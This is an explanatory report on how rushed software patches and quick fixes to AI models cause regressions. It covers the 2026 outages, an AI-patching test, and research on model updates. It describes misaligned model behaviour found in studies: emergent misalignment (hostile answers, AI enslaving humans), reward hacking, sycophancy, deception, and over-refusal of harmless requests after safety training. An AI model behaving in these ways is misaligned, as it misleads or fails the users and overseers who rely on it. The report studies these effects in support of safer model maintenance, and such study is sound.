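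More fixes don't necessarily mean more emergency fixes. Patch Tuesday is a planned release, so most of Microsoft's 1,400 fixes were not emergency fixes in the sense used here. But customers often have to hurry once they receive them. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, so a customer who spends a month testing a patch is exposed for that month. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that there are so many updates that staff do not always have time to test each one fully.

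### What if the failure rate stays the same?

The studies described earlier suggest that about 5 per cent of fixes introduce a new fault. At that rate, 170 fixes would introduce 8 or 9 new faults, and 1,400 would introduce 70. The table shows how these numbers change with the rate.

| Share of fixes that cause a regression | Regressions from 170 fixes | Regressions from 1,400 fixes |
|---|---|---|
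| 0.6% | 1 | 8 |
| 2.5% | 4 | 35 |
| 5% | 8 or 9 | 70 |
| 10% | 17 | 140 |

If Microsoft had halved its failure rate over the year, it would still have caused about four times as many regressions as before. To keep the number of regressions constant, it would have had to cut the rate from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

The 5 per cent rate comes mainly from open-source projects and may not fit Microsoft. Its products include an operating system, the kind of software in which Yin and colleagues found the most bad fixes. The calculation also assumes that each flaw needs its own fix. If an AI tool finds the same mistake in 30 places, one change to a shared function might correct them all, so the 1,400 flaws might need far fewer fixes.

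The flaws that AI finds may also be easier or harder to fix than those that people find. A tool that checks everything will find many simple mistakes that nobody had looked for, and these should be easy to correct. It may also find subtle flaws in old code that no current employee understands, and these may be harder to fix.

The assumption most likely to fail is that each fix still gets the same care. A company making eight times as many fixes has less time for each, unless it also has eight times as many people or better tools. The research on time pressure suggests that quality would then fall and the rate would rise above 5 per cent. New staff help with the workload but don't know the code.

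Most of the 70 regressions would be small, such as a menu that no longer opens on one type of laptop, and would not cause an outage. The cases in the previous chapter show that the conditions for a large failure rarely occur together, but each extra change increases the chance that they will.

### Microsoft's September update

Microsoft's monthly security update, released on 8 September 2026, broke several features. *Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists problems with Remote Desktop, which lets someone control one computer from another; Hyper-V, which runs several virtual computers on a single machine; virtual computers running Linux; and USB audio. Microsoft had issued an emergency repair by 17 September.

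A planned security update thus created the need for an emergency fix. Until that fix arrived, some customers probably had to choose between living with the fault and uninstalling the whole update, which would reopen every security hole it had closed. Windows normally installs a month's fixes as one package, so an office that relied on Remote Desktop could not remove only the faulty change.

The September failures followed a record number of fixes, but they do not show that updates have become less reliable. If 5 per cent of fixes cause a regression, the chance that a month with 170 fixes has none is about 1 in 6,000 (0.95^170). We would therefore have expected regressions in an update even before AI began finding so many flaws. To detect a change, researchers would need to compare the number of regressions with the number of fixes each month.

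### Five outages in six days

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, five large American organisations had serious outages.

Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and Teams, failed on 12 November. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, traces it to a defect in Windows on the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, the company's email service. A July update had introduced the defect, which did no visible harm until three ordinary conditions coincided. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of gateways in use, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its daily peak.

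Under this load, gateways with the defect stopped responding, and the service automatically sent their traffic to the others. Maintenance had cut gateway capacity by 14 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). If 100 servers each handled 100 requests a second, the same cut would leave 86 servers with about 116 requests each. If 20 of those stopped responding, the other 66 would have to handle about 152 each, even before the extra Teams traffic, and more of them would fail. More than 80 per cent of the affected gateways eventually stopped responding.

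Microsoft's tests might have missed the defect even with more time. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that the newer servers in use were more vulnerable than those in the test labs. A staged rollout in July could also have missed the defect, unless it started on newer servers under unusually heavy load.

The next day, 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the time as about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and the reason as a technical problem. The FAA blamed an equipment issue during an upgrade of its telecommunications network, and transport secretary Sean Duffy said the contractor L3Harris had been updating old technology at a remote site, according to Berger and Rose (2026) in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during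 telecoms network upgrade*.

Other reports describe a flood of data from two sites (Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*) and a network update that caused a restart and then a crash (CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*). Both may describe parts of the same failure, since equipment that restarts can send out a burst of data. The ground stop lasted about five hours.

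On 16 November, thousands of bank customers had trouble with their online accounts after what JPMorgan Chase called a technical issue. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) report in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that the trouble seemed to affect both Chase's own customers and people at other banks trying to send money to or from Chase. The bank later blamed a software bug in an "on-premise hardware system", meaning equipment on its own sites, according to Slashdot's *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (2026).

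Apple and the NSA also had outages on 17 November. Apple lost services including the App Store and Apple Music after an internal update, and iCloud sign-in was among those still affected later (CBS News, *Apple says some services remain disrupted after outages caused by internal update*). The NSA lost NSANet, the internal network its employees use for classified information. It called this "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". People familiar with the network said it appeared to be fixed on 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

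| Date | What failed | Cause its owner gave | Was a security patch involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A Windows defect from July, exposed by maintenance and heavy traffic | Not established; the type of July update is unclear |
| 13 November | The FAA's communications network | An equipment issue during an upgrade | No sign of one |
| 16 November | Chase's online banking | A software bug in its own equipment | Yes, according to a senator's office and unnamed sources |
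| 17 November | The NSA's classified network | Scheduled routine maintenance | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |
| 17 November | Apple's online services | An internal update | Not established |

### Were rushed patches to blame?

The evidence is strongest for the NSA outage. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that patches for a flaw in PHP had caused outages, including the one at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the same explanation to several other sources.

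PHP is a programming language that many websites use, and a fix to it changes the software that runs all of a site's pages. Suppose the online shop's website is written in PHP. To install the fix, the engineer puts a new version of PHP on every server and restarts each one. She hasn't edited the delivery form or the gift-card page, but both now run on a version of PHP they have never run on before.

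However, the NSA's patch may not have been rushed. *US agencies urge fixes for programming language flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 21 October, four weeks before the outage, US agencies urged organisations to fix PHP flaws. If the NSA was patching the same flaws, it had some time to prepare. The NSA also said the maintenance was scheduled. The patch dealt with an urgent problem, but a planned installation after several weeks is closer to ordinary maintenance than to the engineer's late-night repair. Four weeks may still have been too short for a large classified network.

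The evidence about the banks is less direct. Stanciuc cites a report in The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress in private talks that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. The newspaper based its report on three people familiar with the talks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave Forlini a similar explanation. The two reports may not be independent, because Warner's office could have heard about the same talks.

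JPMorgan's own explanation fits either account, since a patch can introduce a software bug. The bank executives would also have had a reason to blame patches, because a flood of new flaws is less embarrassing than poor testing. The list of affected banks is also uncertain. Forlini lists Bank of America among the banks with outages that week, while Bussewitz and Sweet report that its services had no problems that Monday.

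On 18 November, Clayton told a House of Representatives committee that there was no indication the outages were related. He called them "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also said they had different causes, according to *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026).

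Clayton's testimony mainly addressed the fear of a coordinated attack, so it need not contradict the reports about patching. The day before, he had told CNBC that many organisations were patching and upgrading their systems, and that such work sometimes causes failures. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, reports that officials at the hearing again attributed the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching. Pressure to patch could have contributed to several of the outages even if they were separate incidents.

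For most of the five outages, though, nobody has shown that it did. The FAA's contractor was updating old equipment, and the defect at Microsoft was about four months old. At least four of the outages involved an update, an upgrade or maintenance, but this is not surprising, since changes triggered most of the outages in Google's large sample long before AI tools began finding so many flaws. A cluster of outages also draws attention to later ones that might otherwise have been minor news.

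Several security specialists think the volume of patches is a cause of the outages. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security says that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks attributed some of the outages to a "deluge of patches". This is plausible, but neither explained how he knew what had failed, and both run companies that sell security products.

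None of these explanations comes from an independent investigation. The most detailed, Microsoft's report of 20 November, is the company's account of its own failure. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reported warnings from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime. These warnings concerned the general risk and were not findings about what went wrong that week.

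### Would it be safer to patch less?

By a crude comparison, patching appears to cause more problems than it prevents. If attackers exploited Microsoft's 1,400 October flaws at the same rate as this year's CVEs in general, they would use about 19 of them. At a 5 per cent failure rate, fixing all 1,400 would cause 70 regressions.

But an exploited flaw can do much more harm than a regression. A regression may silence a headset, while an attacker may copy a company's customer records, which nobody can undo. The exploitation rate is also low partly because people patch. If they stopped, attackers would have more reason to use the flaws left open.

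Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. He expects the number of new flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the old ones. The present danger would then be temporary, provided repairs and new code don't add flaws as fast as companies remove them.

### Are AI-written fixes safer?

If AI could also write reliable fixes, companies could handle the extra flaws without rushing. The most detailed test described here suggests that, in mid-2026, AI could not yet do so for difficult flaws without careful checking. The security company 1Password published the test in August 2026 as *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* and updated the report in October.

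The researchers chose six flaws in open-source software, including Linux, the Chrome browser and the mail server Exim. Fixing each flaw required changes in several places, and all six were recent, so the AI models being tested were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. The researchers gave each flaw to OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 under three set-ups and nine different prompts, and asked for 20 patches with each combination. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it.

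This produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix, and sorted the other 6,080 by result:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and left everything else working | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaved | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67 per cent of the patches to succeed fully. Wrong guidance explains only part of the shortfall, because even when the models received only correct information, 31 per cent of their patches succeeded, compared with 15 per cent when they received incorrect information.

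The models made mistakes that human developers also make. Underhill (2026) reports in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that they often blocked the attack they had been shown but overlooked similar code elsewhere, as Linux developers did with tmpfs. Most of the failures were incomplete fixes. About 49 per cent of the patches left at least one route to the flaw open, while only 2.2 per cent opened a new one.

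More than a third of the patches that closed a flaw were fragile, because they blocked access to a dangerous function instead of removing it. For example, Spring AI, a tool for building AI applications, had a flaw that passed an attacker's text to a component that would run it as code. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the text. The proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one, so it no longer mattered what an attacker typed. If fragile patches were equally common among the fully successful ones, only about 16 per cent of all the patches closed the flaw cleanly and robustly.

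The results with incorrect guidance matter most for emergencies. Underhill reports that the models often followed the guidance even when their own tests contradicted it. Engineers in a hurry often start with the wrong diagnosis, as Cloudflare's did in November 2025 when they suspected an attack. An engineer who gives a model her first guess may therefore get a convincing patch for the wrong problem.

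### How far does the test apply?

The 74 per cent of AI patches that fell short can't be fairly compared with the 5 to 25 per cent of human fixes that fail. The human figures cover fixes that developers had reviewed, tested and released, many of them for simple flaws. 1Password counted the AI's first drafts, for flaws it had chosen because they were hard. A fair comparison would give human engineers the same six flaws, with similar limits on time and information, and count their first drafts too.

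The large number of patches reveals little about flaws beyond the six tested. Success rates varied considerably among those six, so the overall 26 per cent could have been much higher or lower with a different selection. The researchers also kept to default settings and cost limits, and they acknowledge critics' suggestion that this may have held the models back. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. 1Password published the patches and its software, so others can check how it classified the patches.

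Evidence from ordinary programming is more encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they proposed doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise.

Even if the share of changes that get reverted stays the same, twice as many changes means twice as many reverts. Reverts also miss some failures, because developers often correct a bad change with another edit, as they usually did in Woo and colleagues' data. Most ordinary changes are not repairs to complicated security flaws. This firm also may not be typical, since DORA's wider survey found a link between AI tools and instability.

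AI patches are cheap to generate. 1Password paid an average of $2.11 per attempt with OpenAI's model and $2.81 with Anthropic's, including automatic checks, so 20 attempts would cost about $42 to $56. At a 26 per cent success rate, about 15 of the 20 patches would be bad on average, and all 20 might be, because attempts at the same hard flaw tend to fail together. Somebody would have to find any good ones, and 1Password's figures leave out the cost of confirming that a patch works. Anthropic, commenting on the study, said that models can now generate patches faster than people can verify them. It recommended testing patches by running the software instead of only reading the code, and keeping experts as the final reviewers.

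## Why does a quick change to an AI model alter behaviour it was not aimed at?

A quick change to an AI model can alter unrelated behaviour because many of the model's behaviours depend on the same weights. In ordinary software, the shop's engineer can search the code for every page that uses the telephone check, including the gift-card page she might otherwise overlook. A language model has no equivalent code to search. It turns the text of a conversation into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer, to choose each next word. The same weights help it write a poem, explain a prescription and answer a question about a late parcel.

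Changing an AI model's weights changes the calculation behind all the model's answers. A new system prompt leaves the weights as they were but changes the text at the start of every new conversation. In either case, most answers may stay much the same, but it is hard to find the ones that don't.

### Better on average, worse on some questions

Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 questions before and after an update. The old version gets 900 right and the new version gets 920, so the score rises by 2 percentage points. But the new version has gained 60 correct answers and lost 40:

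| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 860 | 40 |
| **Old version wrong** | 60 | 40 |

Researchers call the 40 lost answers *negative flips*. They make up half of the new version's 80 mistakes, and a user who relied on one of those answers now has a worse model. An update that gained 20 answers and lost none would also have scored 920.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the *negative flip rate* as the share of all test items that go from right to wrong, which is 4 per cent in this example. They studied programs that recognise objects in pictures. Two copies of one program, trained on the same pictures from different random starting points, were each right 78.3 per cent of the time but differed on 10.4 per cent of the pictures. Replacing one with the other would therefore turn about 5 per cent of the results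 from right to wrong without changing the score. Even when they replaced an early program, AlexNet, with the much more accurate ResNet-152, about 3 per cent of the pictures flipped from right to wrong.

*Focal distillation* reduces the flips by training the new program to match the old one's output, with extra emphasis on the pictures that the old one got right. In one test, it cut the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3 to 30.5 per cent. Averaging the results of several programs lowered the negative flip rate further, to 1.70 per cent, but needed about 16 times as many weights.

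*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) applied the idea to language programs that turn a sentence into a diagram, such as one of its grammar. It also measured the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips, which is 50 per cent in the example above.

These rates don't transfer directly to an urgent fix for a chatbot. Yan and colleagues trained their programs from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts from the old weights and so probably causes fewer flips. Chatbots also pick words partly at random, so a single version can give both right and wrong answers to the same question. To tell a flip caused by the change from chance, a company has to ask each question several times before and after the change.

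### Friendlier models made more mistakes

A seemingly harmless change to a chatbot's style can make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer, keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on questions with checkable answers.

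The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 points on general trivia. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the gap grew to 11 points.

Standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics would have missed almost all of this. Only the smallest model did noticeably worse on either test, losing 8.6 points on general knowledge. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A company that checked only general knowledge, mathematics and refusals would probably have released the warm version.

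Ibrahim and colleagues then trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold tone. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so warmth, not fine-tuning in general, had caused the errors. Asking for warmth in the system prompt instead caused similar errors, but smaller and less consistent ones.

A fix for one kind of misbehaviour can strengthen another. *Consistency training* teaches a model to behave the same way when incidental details of a request change. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy. They suggest that the method reinforces whatever a model already does consistently, and some models flatter users very consistently. They had deliberately given their test models these faults, so models in public use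 may react differently.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a side effect of fine-tuning that they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks to make it write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the work, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers recommended violence, and others suggested that AI should enslave humans.

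The 20 per cent figure probably exaggerates the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it comes from eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained two copies of each, one on insecure code and one on secure code, so that any harm from fine-tuning in general would affect both. They then had each copy complete 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

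GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both training runs. Those two were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs.

The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of 40 steps and showed no measurable misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided the misalignment by stopping early and still kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. In the other two, they would have kept 75 and 87 per cent.

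Early stopping would be harder in an emergency because the team would have to save several versions of the model during training and test each on a wide range of subjects. A team in a hurry may test only the final version, and only on the fault it was trying to fix.

### How much depends on the model and the test

The largest comparison so far found big differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight harmful behaviours on other subjects. They scored each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

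(rate after training − rate before training) ÷ (1 − rate before training)

If a model deceived users in 20 per cent of tests before training and 60 per cent afterwards, its score would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two were the newest models tested, which is encouraging, but Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.425 for deception. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method may have changed too little of it to have much effect. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

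Schreiber and Goldstein found that large models were more vulnerable, but a newer study, whose largest model had 70 billion weights, found no clear link between a model's size and its score. The training examples may explain the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein relied mainly on insecure code, which had a weak effect in the newer study. Bad advice seems to have a stronger effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to prompts on other subjects 27 to 35 per cent of the time.

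A short test for general bad behaviour can miss the particular behaviour that changed. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored zero on Betley's eight original questions, but their score for discrimination rose by 0.18. Among pairs of trained models with the same result on those eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to distrust quick tests. It found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once largely because the good and bad training answers differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick realignment disappeared, and they could push a model into misalignment and back repeatedly. A team could easily be misled in the same way and believe its urgent fix had taught the model a better rule.

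All these experiments used bad examples on purpose, whereas a company repairing a model would use good ones. The experiments show that the effects of narrow training can spread and that mislabelled or contaminated data is dangerous, but not that a well-made fix is likely to turn a chatbot hostile. The loss of accuracy in models trained to be warm is a more realistic example of what could go wrong.

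### Correcting one fact at a time

Suppose a chatbot gives out an old telephone number for a poisons helpline. Retraining takes too long, so the company might try *model editing*, which changes a small part of the weights to replace one fact. The most common technique treats part of the model as a kind of lookup table. One list of numbers, the key, represents the question, and the table turns it into another list, the value, which leads to the answer. The editing program takes these steps:

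1. Find the key that the model produces for the helpline's number.
2. Calculate a value that would make the model give the new number.
3. Adjust the table so that the key leads to the new value, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

Editing a model to change one behaviour usually alters others at least slightly, because the model uses the same weights for all inputs. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that editing less than 1 per cent of a model's weights could significantly affect its general abilities.

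One edit usually does little harm, but the damage accumulates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, edited models repeatedly and tested their knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Most methods did little damage in the first 20 edits, though one ruined the model in fewer than ten. Some methods then failed quickly, while a few lasted for hundreds of edits. After 10,000 edits with three leading methods, the models answered every question with random characters or nothing. The models also became somewhat less safe after only dozens of edits.

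Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain the collapse as a feedback loop. In the simplest version of the technique, each edit changes the overall size of the table like this:

size² after = size² before + (size² of new value − size² of old value) ÷ size² of key

The new value is usually larger than the old one, so the table grows. The editing program then calculates larger values from the larger table, so the growth compounds. If each edit made the table 0.1 per cent larger, it would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 55 times after 4,000. The rest of the model never learned to work with such large numbers.

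Their remedy rescales each new value to a fixed size before writing it into the table. On average, this raised the success rate of edits in long sequences from 52 to 89 per cent, and performance showed no clear decline over sequences of about 20,000 edits. But the edits still affected unrelated facts. In one test of Llama 3, the score for leaving those facts unchanged fell from 90 per cent before editing to 60 per cent after the full sequence.

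Other new methods also keep working through more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes three that largely preserved general abilities over long sequences of edits, while several others collapsed. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports similar results for a different method in a test of 5,000 edits.

An emergency seldom calls for thousands of edits, but a company may make a series of corrections, each harmless on its own, and test each only on the fact it was meant to change. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the company should also retest the model's general abilities every few edits.

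### Training a model to refuse

When users find a way to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot, an obvious fix is to train it on similar requests with refusals as the correct answers. This works, but the model also begins to refuse harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured the intended and unintended effects of safety training in three small models. After the training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B resisted more than 75 per cent. But the models also refused more than 20 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A typical example would be a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

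Each refusal example used in training makes the model more likely to refuse every prompt it processes in a similar way. These include other harmful prompts, as intended, but also harmless prompts that are similar enough to them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chance of refusing even an ordinary prompt reached about 10 per cent in the early and middle stages of training. Stopping training early helps against emergent misalignment, but it might make over-refusal worse.

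The choice of harmless training examples strongly affects over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to triggers, which are harmless parts of harmful requests. For example, "drop", "inject" and "execute" can be warning signs of a request to attack a database, but they are also everyday terms in database work. Over-refusal remained strong when a general collection of harmless questions was added to the training, but harmless questions containing the same triggers reduced it, even with far fewer examples.

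The wording of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on statements of refusal with models trained only on the reasons for refusing. Those trained on reasons refused fewer harmless requests, with either 256 or 2,048 examples.

Both remedies take work that a hurried team may skip. The harmful requests are already in the incident report, but somebody has to write the matching harmless ones. The team also needs a separate test for over-refusal. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench test for this with harmless prompts that sound risky.

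### Adding a line to the system prompt

A new line in a system prompt can change how the model follows the other lines. Suppose the online shop's chatbot has an instruction to help customers choose products. After it gives someone dangerous advice about a medicine, the engineer adds "Never discuss health." A customer with an allergy then asks whether a face cream contains nuts. The chatbot answered such questions yesterday, but now it refuses. Neither instruction is wrong by itself, but they conflict on her question.

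A language model can draw on all the preceding text as it generates each word, and nothing in its design stops an instruction in one part of the prompt from affecting the model's response to another part. Putting the new line under its own heading does not isolate it, because the heading is only more text. In ordinary software, a programmer can keep one function from reading another's data.

In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) measured this in an AI agent that scores job advertisements from 1 to 5 for how well they match a candidate. They made three changes to its instructions that should not have affected the score, and tested each version three times on 12 advertisements.

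| Change to the instructions | Average change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Added 200 unrelated lines about judging recipes | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Added one irrelevant job category to the shared rules | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| Changed headings, symbols and the order of sections | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

Only the added job category had a detectable effect. It raised the score for 8 of the 12 advertisements but changed none of the agent's recommendations. A test that checked only the recommendations would have missed this effect, but even a small shift could matter if somebody used the scores to rank thousands of jobs.

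This is weak evidence for interference between unrelated instructions. The experiment was small, and Lin and Liu chose this score because it depended most directly on the table of job categories they had edited. The recipe instructions, which were longer and had nothing to do with jobs, made almost no difference. A new line is probably riskiest when other instructions cover the same subject, as in the face-cream example.

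Format can matter too. Lin and Liu cite a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. That was an extreme case, and the format change in Lin and Liu's own experiment had no clear effect.

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) describes a related problem, in which extra instructions make a model worse at the task itself.

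Long prompts make interference harder to check. *Imperative Interference* (2026) describes a version of the system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that had 56 blocks. Those blocks form 1,540 pairs, and one more block would add another 56. The paper cites work by Mason, who read the prompts of Claude Code and two competing assistants and labelled 21 patterns of interference by hand. It is unclear from reading alone how many of these patterns caused bad answers.

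### An attempt to fix ten failures

The most extensive recent attempt to fix specific faults by training also shows how hard it is to check for side effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included deception, sycophancy, invented facts and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them and building on the best results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

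The agents reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults that people had made proposals for, although the researchers, unlike the agents, could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Chen and colleagues checked every method for side effects on general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. For the ten winning methods, knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight cases and mathematics scores in seven. The fix for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

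The methods passed anyway, because the check could detect only large losses. It rejected a method only if the 95 per cent confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. With 200 questions and a score of about 70 per cent, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so the score has to drop nearly 13 points before the intervals separate. Detecting a 2-point drop this way would take about 8,000 questions. Counting negative flips would take fewer, because it compares the two versions on the same questions.

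In these runs, the agents looked at only one fault at a time, so a fix could have made another fault worse without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues therefore ran more experiments on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, and scored ten kinds of harm together. They rejected any version that significantly worsened at least one of the ten, produced gibberish, showed more awareness of being tested or refused more harmless requests.

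Fixing one kind of harm seldom made another much worse. The main problem was over-refusal, where the model refuses too many harmless requests. Of the 340 scorable versions of the 32-billion-weight model that the agents submitted, 73 failed the checks, 69 of them for over-refusal. The version with the highest safety score was among those that over-refused. It reached 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best acceptable version. In a separate experiment that rewarded the agents for making a model resist a single set of harmful prompts, some methods left the model answering only 6 per cent of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58 per cent.

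Optimising for a single test also produced fixes that were too narrow. One team of agents trained a model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. The winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on the test the agents had worked on. On a second test of the same fault, it closed 2 per cent of the gap (an incomplete fix), and on a third it widened the gap by 12 per cent (a regression).

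The timings give a rough idea of how quickly a model could be fixed in an emergency. Half an hour of training was enough to change a small model, but finding a good method took many attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours when the researchers had it repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model. The best reached a safety score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The faults in all these experiments were well known and already had tests, whereas a team facing a new fault would first have to write a test for it.

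### Which changes are easiest to confine and reverse?

A change is easiest to confine when ordinary software applies it only in certain conversations. For example, the shop could add its health instruction only when a customer is looking at medicines. Everyone else would get the same prompt and weights as before, so the fix could not change their answers. This works only if the software picks the right conversations, and it would miss a customer who asks about a medicine while looking at another product.

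The effects of a new line in everyone's system prompt are much harder to confine, but the line is almost as easy to remove. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest it may also have milder side effects than fine-tuning for the same purpose, though they compared the two methods on only two models and one trait.

Changes to the weights are the hardest to confine, but some are easy to reverse. Many of the experiments above used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A company can remove the additional weights to get the original model back, whereas after ordinary fine-tuning it has to restore a stored copy of the old weights. While the additional weights are in place, they can affect every answer, and emergent misalignment appeared in models trained this way.

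Model edits are easy to reverse only if the newest is removed first. A company can subtract the latest edit exactly if it has recorded the changes to the weights. An older edit is harder to remove because the editing program calculated all the later ones from weights that already included it. Removing it may disturb those later edits, so the company would have to test them again.

None of these studies directly compared how well different changes can be undone, so this ranking is based mainly on how the parts work. Even restoring a system prompt may not take full effect at once. In a conversation already under way, the model still reads its earlier replies, including any written under the faulty instructions, and may keep responding the same way until the user starts a new conversation.

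## What happened when AI companies hurried to correct their models?

Few urgent corrections by AI companies are known to have caused serious new harm. In most public cases, an earlier change caused the damage, and the hurried correction either worked or did not go far enough. The corrections that clearly made a product worse were not emergency fixes.

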